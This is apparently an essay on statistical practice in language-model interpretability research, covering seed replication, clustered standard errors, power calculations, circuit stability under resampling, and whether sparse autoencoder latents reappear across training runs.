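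Scores from two papers are comparable if both used the same type of score, the same corpus, the same describing and judging models with the same prompts, and the same rules for choosing texts and latents. The last condition is easy to overlook. Of the 264 Apertus latents that were active somewhere in the four corpora, only 130 had at least ten activating texts, so a rule requiring ten would discard roughly the rarer half. If any of these conditions differ, researchers can rescore the older autoencoder in their own pipeline, which takes far less compute than training a new one.

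Van der Ben and colleagues propose that papers report the corpus, how texts were selected, the number of draws, the describing model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. The list omits the judge, which they held fixed, although they cite earlier findings that smaller judges give lower detection and fuzzing scores. They also advise caution when the ICC across repeated draws is below 0.5. That threshold is sensible for a study that selects individual latents, but a comparison of averages can be reliable at a much lower ICC, since the detection means were repeatable with an ICC of 0.07.

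### Five datasets are a sample of five

Sparse probing in SAEBench tests each task on 1,000 texts. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Suppose method B's gain in probing accuracy over method A is 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01 on five datasets with 1,000 test texts each. The mean gain is 0.02. If exactly one of the two methods is right on a tenth of the texts, and we treat all 5,000 texts as independent, the standard error of the mean gain is about $\sqrt{0.1/5000} \approx 0.0045$. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.011 to 0.029, so B appears clearly better.

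The calculation changes if the unit is the dataset. The five gains have a standard deviation of 0.022, so the standard error of their mean is $0.022/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.010$. With four degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.78, and the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.048. Both intervals are correct, but the first applies to whether B is better on these five datasets, and the second to whether it would be better on average over other datasets of the same kind. Papers usually claim the second, since few readers care about one particular dataset.

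For $D$ datasets with $n$ texts each, the variance of the mean gain has the same form as the earlier one for training runs and evaluations:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{dataset}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{D\,n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{dataset}}$ is the standard deviation of the true gain between datasets and $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ that of the gain between texts within a dataset. Only more datasets shrink the first term. With the 113 datasets of sae-probes and the same spread between datasets, the standard error would fall to 0.002, and a mean gain of 0.02 would be beyond doubt.

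Tasks from one dataset share its sources and style, so SAEBench's 35 probing tasks provide less evidence for a general claim than 35 independent tasks would. SCR and TPP use two datasets each, which leaves one degree of freedom and a critical $t$ value of 12.7, so almost no gain on these measures could support a general claim by this test. Even 113 datasets are not a random sample of everything a language model might represent. Researchers collected them because labels existed, so the interval applies only to concepts that have labelled data.

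### Sentences from one document are not independent

The same problem occurs within a dataset. Researchers often split documents into sentences or short passages, and passages from one document share an author, a topic and a vocabulary. If a latent responds to legal language and the judge misreads one sentence of a contract, it will probably misread most of the others. The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt{N}$, assumes these mistakes are independent, so the error bar is too small.

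The clustered standard error corrects this. Let $y_{gi}$ be the score on sentence $i$ of document $g$, with $N$ sentences in $G$ documents and an overall mean of $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i}(y_{gi}-\bar{y})\Big)^2}.$$

The formula sums the deviations within each document and then squares each sum. Independent deviations mostly cancel in the sum, while deviations in the same direction add up.

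Suppose a judge classifies 20 sentences, four from each of five documents, and gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 right. Its accuracy is $16/20 = 0.80$, so the expected number of correct answers per document is 3.2. The deviations from it are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.2 and −2.2, and their squares add up to 6.8. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{5}{4}\times 6.8} \approx 0.146,$$

whereas the ordinary formula gives 0.092. With documents of equal length, the clustered figure is simply the standard error of the five document averages. The matching $t$ has $G-1$ degrees of freedom, here four, so the confidence interval widens further. To compare two methods on the same texts, researchers put the difference between the methods' scores on each sentence in place of $y_{gi}$.

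A shortcut is more convenient for planning. If every document supplies $m$ sentences and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores within a document, the variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what the ordinary formula gives. Here $\rho$ is again the intraclass correlation, with documents in place of latents. Adding documents therefore helps far more than taking longer excerpts. If $\rho = 0.3$, 1,000 sentences drawn ten each from 100 documents are equivalent to about 270 independent sentences. If they are drawn fifty each from 20 documents, they are equivalent to about 64, and taking more sentences from those 20 documents would never raise the figure above 67.

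The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. Researchers draw a sample of documents at random with replacement, the same size as the original set, so some documents appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the score on this sample, repeat both steps many times, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error. They have to draw whole documents, because drawing individual sentences would ignore the dependence between sentences in the same document. The bootstrap also works for results that are not averages, such as a list of important components.

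### Resampling in circuit discovery

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuit discovery, the search for the small set of connections inside a model that produces a certain behaviour. Researchers choose the behaviour and know the right answer for every input, so circuit discovery is not label-free, but it has the same statistical structure as label-free methods. It scores each input, averages the scores over a sample, and then selects connections.

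The score for a connection $e$ comes from a pair of inputs, such as a sentence $x$ with a singular noun and a copy $x'$ with a plural one. Researchers run the model on $x$, replace the signal passing through $e$ with its value from $x'$, and measure the change in the output:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e$ is the signal and $Y$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. Computing this exactly for every connection and input is expensive, so Méloux and colleagues did it only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks. The effect of one connection typically varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a common approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

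An average can be precise even when inputs vary widely. With 100 independent inputs, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. But when a method uses these averages to decide which connections to keep in a circuit, a small shift in the averages can change whether every connection near the cut-off is kept or dropped.

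To see how often this happens, the researchers resampled each dataset 100 times and reran the whole search. They used three models and three tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and naming a year later than a given one. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. A value of 0.33 means that two circuits of equal size share half of their connections. The average over pairs of resampled circuits was as follows:

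| Model | Later year | Indirect object | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight results reaches it. Stability evidently depends on the model and task, since GPT-2 small produced the same verb-agreement circuit every time.

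Some of the low values may overstate the effect of sampling. The average index was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.56 with the bootstrap, although fresh datasets also introduce sampling noise. On the indirect-object task, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with fresh datasets, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the resampling, perhaps in dataset size. Circuits that disagree with the full model on two thirds of inputs are also poor evidence about the stability of good circuits.

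As with autointerpretability scores, the choice of procedure mattered at least as much as the sample. The researchers varied several search settings together for GPT-2 small on the later-year task and obtained 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

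## How many training runs a comparison of methods needs

A claim that method B beats method A needs several training runs of each, because rescoring a finished autoencoder cannot show how another run would have turned out. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses the training run as its unit of replication and treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements of it.

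A single run can give the wrong sign for an effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods for training a language model on its own answers. One of them, majority voting, trains the model on the answers that most of its attempts agree on. Accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in the first of three runs but fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. The first run's larger test set does not explain the reversal, because on the 175 problems common to all three runs, the first model gained 20 problems and lost 11, the second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. Another method, STaR, improved accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, so any one run would have given roughly the right answer.

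### Why more evaluations do not replace more runs

Let $y_{sj}$ be the score of training run $s$ in evaluation $j$:

$$y_{sj} = \mu + a_s + e_{sj}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's long-run average, $a_s$ is the amount by which run $s$ is better or worse than that average, and $e_{sj}$ is the noise in one evaluation. The terms $a_s$ have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ and the terms $e_{sj}$ have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{within}}$. With $r$ runs and $m$ evaluations of each, the mean score has the variance given earlier:

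$$\bar{y} = \mu + \frac{1}{r}\sum_s a_s + \frac{1}{rm}\sum_s\sum_j e_{sj}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{r\,m}.$$

Every evaluation of run $s$ contains the same $a_s$, so averaging over evaluations leaves it unchanged. The formula also applies if $m$ counts checkpoints instead of evaluations, but the second term then shrinks more slowly because neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar errors.

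Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}} = 0.010$ and $\sigma_{\text{within}} = 0.004$, and method B leads method A by 0.012. If the methods were equally good, the gap between their mean scores would have a variance of twice the expression above. The table shows how often B would lead by at least 0.012 through luck alone:

| Design | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that B leads by 0.012 or more |
|---|---|---|
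| One run each, one evaluation | 0.0152 | 22% |
| One run each, five evaluations | 0.0144 | 20% |
| One run each, unlimited evaluations | 0.0141 | 20% |
| Five runs each, one evaluation per run | 0.0068 | 4% |

These percentages include only gaps in B's favour. A two-sided test doubles them, so even five runs of each method give a p-value of 0.08.

A researcher with one run of each method might enter five evaluations per method into an ordinary t-test. The test accounts only for evaluation noise, so the gap has a standard error of 0.0025 and the p-value is about 0.0015. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. At these noise levels, the test would find a significant difference between two equally good methods about two times in three. With a hundred evaluations per method, it would do so 94% of the time, because averaging more evaluations reduces the evaluation noise but not the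 difference between the two runs.

The simplest remedy is to average all evaluations of each run and test those averages. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of an alternative way to train neural networks, does this in its original experiments. It averages three draws of one random component within each training seed and counts each seed as one observation. *General progress* keeps the checkpoints separate and either adds a term for each run to the statistical model, like $a_s$ above, or clusters the standard errors by run, in the same way as for sentences from one document.

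If a training run takes $c$ times as much compute as an evaluation, the design that reaches a given precision with the least compute uses $m = (\sigma_{\text{within}}/\sigma_{\text{train}})\sqrt{c}$ evaluations per run. In the example, that is two evaluations if training takes 25 times as much compute. Any remaining compute should go into more runs.

Researchers usually score all runs on the same datasets, which adds another source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) deals with this problem in reinforcement learning, where two kinds of network learn to act on a set of maps. Its statistical model has separate terms for the seed, the map, the combination of the two (a seed may do unusually well on one map) and evaluation noise. With $D$ datasets in place of maps, such a model implies

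$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}\times\text{data}}^2}{rD} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{rDm}.$$

In a comparison of two methods, a dataset's shared difficulty cancels out, and $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ describes how much the gain varies between datasets. More training runs do not reduce that term. In the earlier example of five datasets, the gains had a standard deviation of 0.022, so the mean gain would still have a standard error of about 0.010 after a hundred runs.

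### Four similar autoencoders, three runs each

Chanin measured seed noise for the kind of small design change that papers often test. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The variants differed only in how many random sizes the training code drew for the nested sets of latents at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens per run. He evaluated nine checkpoints from each of the twelve runs, which gave 108 scores for each of 34 measures. Many of these measures are the same evaluation at different settings of $k$ or $N$.

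For each measure, Chanin calculated three variances:

- $V_{\text{variant}}$, the variance between the four variants' mean scores
- $V_{\text{seed}}$, the variance between the averages of runs of the same variant
- $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$, the variance between checkpoints of the same run

He then divided $V_{\text{variant}}$ by the sum of all three. In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so he used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference. Only seven of the 34 measures exceeded it: reconstruction error, two closely related measures (explained variance and cosine similarity), the share of latents that are ever active, sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, and RAVEL disentanglement.

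The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, so it leaves out any effect of the training seed. If the variants are equal on a measure and the seed causes all the variation, $V_{\text{variant}}$ will on average be a third of $V_{\text{seed}}$, because each variant's mean is an average of three runs. The variant share will then be around 25%, and the measure would pass the 20% threshold more than half of the time.

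A test at the level of runs avoids this. If the variants are equal, $3V_{\text{variant}}/V_{\text{seed}}$ should be close to 1, and it follows an F-distribution with 3 and 8 degrees of freedom. The last two columns of this table apply the test to Chanin's rounded shares:

| Measure | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint | $3V_{\text{variant}}/V_{\text{seed}}$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% | over 200 | below 0.001 |
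| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% | 10.1 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 25% | 9% | 66% | 8.3 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| Autointerpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| SCR top-20 | 15% | 68% | 17% | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence | 12% | 4% | 84% | 9.0 | 0.006 |
| SCR top-10 | 9% | 45% | 46% | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% | 0.2 | 0.89 |

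RAVEL disentanglement no longer passes. SCR top-20 provides no evidence of a difference between the variants, although Chanin counts it as weak evidence. Its seed noise alone would typically produce a larger variant share than the observed 15%. KL divergence, which measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, distinguishes the variants, although it is not among Chanin's seven. Its variant share is low because the checkpoint variance includes steady change during training, a bias that Chanin acknowledges. The autointerpretability result is weak because one or two of the 34 measures would reach a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

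Chanin used the same three seed numbers for all four variants. If a seed helps or harms all of them alike, the run-level test overstates the relevant noise and may miss real differences, perhaps including the one on RAVEL disentanglement.

Chanin also recorded which of the four variants scored best under each seed. On nine of the 34 measures, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing at $k = 1$, each of the three seeds had a different winner. Pure noise would produce three different winners in $\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 37.5\%$ of cases, or on about thirteen measures, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and not as separate evidence. On nine other measures the same variant won under all three seeds, whereas chance would produce about two such measures. The winner still depended on the measure, since the variant with one random size always had the lowest reconstruction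 error and the variant with two always had the highest sae-probes score at $k = 5$.

### How many runs a gain of a given size requires

Three runs per variant are too few to show that the variants are equally good on the remaining measures. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain that researchers want to detect. For a true gain $\Delta$, a two-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 80%, the approximate number of runs per method is

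$$r \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{m}.$$

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. Because researchers must estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, the t-test needs about one more run per method than the formula gives.

In the invented example, $\sigma = 0.0108$ for a single evaluation per run. If B's true gain is 0.012, the formula gives 12.6, and the t-test needs 14 runs of each method. Evaluating every run five times lowers this only to 13. The next table gives the requirement for other gains, along with the power of a study with three runs per method:

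| True gain divided by $\sigma$ | Gain in the example | Runs per method for 80% power | Power with three runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 64 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 17 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.016 | 9 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 6 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 4 | 78% |

Three runs per method are nearly enough to detect a gain of three standard deviations, but far too few to detect one of half a standard deviation. A study with five runs per method would detect the gain of 0.012 only about a third of the time. With three runs, it would do so less than a fifth of the time, and the studies that detected the gain would report an average of about 0.022, nearly twice its true size.

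*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) introduced this kind of calculation to researchers in reinforcement learning, where runs are also noisy and compute-intensive. The calculation requires an estimate of $\sigma$ before the main study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, suggests running a pilot of around ten seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement worth detecting. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ spans 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A pilot of three seeds is much less useful because the interval spans about half to six times the estimate, and the required number of runs grows with the square of $\sigma$.

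Some claims need fewer runs than this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with ten seeds per configuration. The seed could substantially affect how well an autoencoder learned the concepts, but the averages and the best runs showed the same overall trends. A trend can be clear even when the difference between two neighbouring configurations isn't, because it draws on runs from many configurations.

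### What three runs against three can establish

A permutation test compares two methods without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. If the methods are equally good, every way of assigning the labels A and B to the runs is equally likely. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. With three runs of each method, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ assignments. Even if all three B runs beat all three A runs, reversing the labels gives an equally large gap in the other direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/20 = 0.10$.

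| Runs of each method | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

A paper with only one baseline run needs at least 19 runs of the new method to reach even a one-sided p-value of 0.05. If the methods are equal, the chance that the baseline run is the worst of all $r + 1$ runs is $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the number of runs of the new method.

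A t-test can give much smaller p-values with three runs because it uses the size of the gaps, at the price of assuming normally distributed scores. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide an example. Their method, SASA, replaces single latents with small groups of latents that become active together. They measured absorption, a fault in which the main latents for a concept fail to respond and other latents represent it instead. Averaged over ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours, the results on GPT-2 over three seeds were as follows:

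| Method | Mean absorption | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% | 18.0 points |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% | 1.4 points |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% | 3.6 points |
| SASA | 23.9% | 4.4 points |

These figures imply that SASA's worst result was better than the best result of any other method, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10 for each comparison. The non-pooled t-test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for SASA against Matryoshka. The gap between SASA and TopK is larger, but the t-test's p-value is about 0.10 because the TopK scores vary so much. The standard deviations are also unreliable with so few seeds. The largest is thirteen times the smallest, but a ratio at least that large would occur in about 4% of experiments even if all four methods were equally noisy.

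How to interpret these p-values also depends on what the seeds controlled, which the caption doesn't specify beyond "three seeds". Dalili and Mahdavi state that their autointerpretability scores use evaluation seeds. They also report a standard deviation of 1.8 points in first-letter absorption for a published autoencoder on Mistral-7B. That autoencoder's weights are fixed, so the variation can't come from retraining. If the GPT-2 figures likewise come from rescoring one trained autoencoder per method, the tests don't account for variation between training runs.

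Colas and colleagues warn that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. Three scores per method are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed. When the two tests disagree, as they do for SASA and Matryoshka, the best way to resolve the disagreement is to run each method a fourth time, because the permutation test can then give a p-value as low as 0.029.

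### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can reduce the noise by training both methods with the same seeds and analysing the difference between B and A for each seed. If the two scores for a seed have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean difference over $r$ pairs is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{r}.$$

If each pair of runs uses the same seed for both methods, a seed that helps both equally doesn't change the difference between their scores. In the invented example with $\rho = 0.5$, nine pairs would detect a gain of 0.012 with 80% power, whereas an unpaired study would need 14 runs of each method.

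The saving depends on what the shared seed makes the same. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations* explains, a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses, but not the program's result. Two autoencoders of the same size that share a seed may start from identical weights and see the same data in the same order, but if one method draws extra random numbers before setting its weights, their starting weights will be unrelated. *Memory or a Clock?* trains both of its networks on the same 30 seeds, but only one network has a memory, so their weights cannot match exactly. The shared seed can still give both networks the training maps in the same order.

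Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom from $2r - 2$ to $r - 1$, where $r$ is the number of pairs. With five pairs, the critical $t$ rises from 2.31 to 2.78, so the paired confidence interval is typically narrower only if $\rho$ exceeds about 0.31. With three pairs, $\rho$ must exceed about 0.58. The permutation test for paired runs flips the signs of the differences in all $2^r$ combinations, so its smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^r$. This is 0.063 for five pairs, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six.

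*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* calculates its intervals from the differences between methods for each seed, and cautions that repeating the same seeds at several network widths does not make the widths independent replicates. A team that runs seeds 0 to 4 at three widths therefore cannot treat the fifteen pairs of runs as independent. It can instead average each seed's differences over the widths and analyse the five averages.

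### When runs are too expensive to repeat

The usual objection to more training runs is cost. Chanin himself trained four more autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each. He used only one seed for each, citing the expense. But scoring the checkpoints in his project took far more compute than training the autoencoders, so he could have scored fewer checkpoints and used the compute to train more seeds.

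Chanin adds that these designs differ so much that one run of each broadly suffices. That is plausible for some measures, but his evidence leaves out seed noise. His signal-to-noise ratio, which is 4.2 for sparse probing at $k = 1$, divides the spread between designs by the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run. But in the smaller experiment, the seed variance on that measure was about three times the checkpoint variance. If the same held for the longer runs, including both kinds of noise would roughly halve the ratio.

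*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) recommends training from several initialisations, but suggests varying the text-generation process where further training is not feasible, as with large language models. This is not a substitute for more training runs, because it only adds observations of the same trained model. It reduces the second term of the variance formula but not $\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$.

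Repeating the comparison at a smaller scale is more informative because it provides an estimate of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$. Twelve small runs of four variants, as in Chanin's experiment, give a pooled standard deviation $s$ with eight degrees of freedom. If the noise is the same at the larger scale, a gap between two methods with one large run each is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds $2.306 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.26\,s$. With the noise in the invented example, this threshold is 0.035. The assumption of equal noise is strong, since larger or longer runs could be more or less sensitive to the seed. A second large run of even one method would provide a rough check.

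*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* uses more seeds for smaller models in its experiments on controlled domains: three to five per size for models of up to 64 million parameters, and one to three for models of 163 and 431 million. It also identifies the results that come from single runs, including one from a model with seven billion parameters.

A team with only one training run per method can still make the narrower claim that one particular trained autoencoder scores higher than another. For that claim, evaluation noise is the only noise that matters, and the thresholds for repeated evaluations apply. Users of a public collection such as Gemma Scope often need nothing more, because they will work with the exact weights that were compared. The result gives little guidance to someone who wants to train a new autoencoder with the winning method.

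## Whether a second training run finds the same features

A claim that a language model has a particular feature, such as one for legal citations, needs at least a second training run in which the same latent returns. If the latent appears under only one training seed, it may reflect the autoencoder's starting weights rather than the language model. A latent that returns could still be an artefact, because the two runs share a design and usually the same data. A claim that one method scores higher than another on average does not require the same latents to return, since two runs of a method can reach the same average with quite different latents.

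### Pairing up the latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 30,407 in another. Researchers compare latents by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Unrelated directions rarely have a high cosine by chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to a given latent typically has a cosine of only about 0.15.

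Suppose run A has the latents a1, a2 and a3, and run B has b1, b2 and b3. If every latent simply takes its nearest neighbour, a1 and a2 both choose b1. Hungarian matching instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine:

1. In each row, replace every cosine by its distance from the largest cosine in that row. This is the cost of not getting the best partner.
2. In each column, subtract the smallest cost from all the costs.
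3. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and each column. These zeros are the pairing.

| | Cosines with b1, b2, b3 | Costs after step 1 | Costs after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90, 0.75, 0.10 | 0, 0.15, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0.80 |
| a2 | 0.85, 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 0.55, 0.65 | 0, 0.40, 0.65 |
| a3 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25, 0 | 0.35, 0.10, 0 |

The zeros pair a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3, for a total cosine of 2.00. Pairing a1 with its closest match, b1, would leave a2 with b2 and reduce the total to 1.60. The subtractions don't change which pairing is best, because every pairing uses one entry from each row and each column, so all six totals change equally. If the zeros don't give a complete pairing after step 2, the algorithm makes further subtractions until they do. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's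 research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory to match two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each.

Matching gives every latent a partner, even when the match is as poor as a3's, so researchers also need a rule for which pairs count as shared. Paulo and Belrose match encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the table shows decoder cosines, and the encoder matching yields the same three pairs with cosines of 0.74, 0.62 and 0.35, only a1 is shared.

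The 0.7 threshold is a convention. According to EleutherAI, it excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. It is fairly lenient, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Two runs with different starting weights shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. These numbers are the same in the first version of the paper, from January 2025, and the version published at ICLR 2026.

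An earlier post by EleutherAI, however, reports 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia set-up. With so many latents, treating each as an independent draw gives a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points, so something else must have differed, perhaps the seeds or the training code. An overlap figure needs an error bar that reflects differences between runs. With $r$ runs, researchers can leave out one run at a time, recompute the average overlap $\theta_{(-i)}$ from the remaining pairs, and apply the jackknife formula:

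$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r-1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\big(\theta_{(-i)} - \bar\theta\,\big)^2}.$$

Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run belongs to eight of them, so treating the pairs as independent would make the error bar too small.

Paulo and Belrose did nine training runs. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in a new run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1\%$ would be missing from all eight other runs. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, which an average overlap does not show.

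A latent that a second training run doesn't find can still have a clear meaning. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its matched counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples for a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so they show that these latents exist but not how common they are. On average, latents found in more runs had higher scores.

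Overlap between training runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders had higher overlap than TopK ones, and earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders with fewer latents had found overlap above 90%. On Pythia, overlap fell as the number of latents or the number active at once increased.

### When a shared seed imitates agreement

Training does not always move a latent far from its starting direction. If two autoencoders start from the same weights, latent 12 in one begins identical to latent 12 in the other, and some of that resemblance may remain even if the two train on different activations. A latent that never becomes active may hardly move and would then count as a near-perfect match. Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree on a match does little to prevent this, because training code often starts the decoder as a copy of the encoder.

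This concern applies to Gemma Scope, because every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, as the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose. Other researchers had used Gemma Scope to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think those researchers' positive results likely depend on the shared seed. Some of the agreement may be real, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but comparing autoencoders that share a seed cannot show how much.

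The positions of matched latents can show whether a shared start affected the matching. If two runs start independently, the matching pairs only about one latent $i$ with latent $i$ in the other run, whatever the size of the autoencoder. If it does so for thousands of latents, a shared start is probably responsible.

Training on data in the same order could have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose used the same order in all their runs, so runs on different texts might agree less.

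### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent returns. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For latent $i$ of one run, with decoder direction $d_i$, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contain a close counterpart:

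$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This rule lets several latents match the same counterpart, but switching to one-to-one matching barely changed the result. The rule also has no encoder condition, which makes it looser than Paulo and Belrose's, so the average $\hat p_i$ of about 0.75 is not comparable with their 42%.

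Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The paper elsewhere reports 45% and 8% for nominally the same configuration, so these shares are uncertain by several points.

In this set-up, a latent that returns in a second run has roughly a two-in-three chance of being stable and less than a 1% chance of being unstable, while one that does not return has about a 40% chance of being unstable. Calculating these odds requires knowing how stability varies across all latents. Without that knowledge, a lower bound is still available. If a latent returns in all of $n$ other runs, its return probability is at least $0.05^{1/n}$, with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.05 for one other run and 0.69 for eight, and it takes 59 runs to reach 0.95.

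Gerasimov and colleagues also compared what the two groups contribute by setting randomly chosen latents to zero. Removing stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). It more than makes up for the difference in frequency, so the comparison, if anything, overstated the effect of the unstable latents.

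Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases. Stability also depends on what the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group largely disappeared.

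A design can gain stability by reconstructing less, so comparisons between designs need care. The next table shows results for GPT-2. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder to work at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
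| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |

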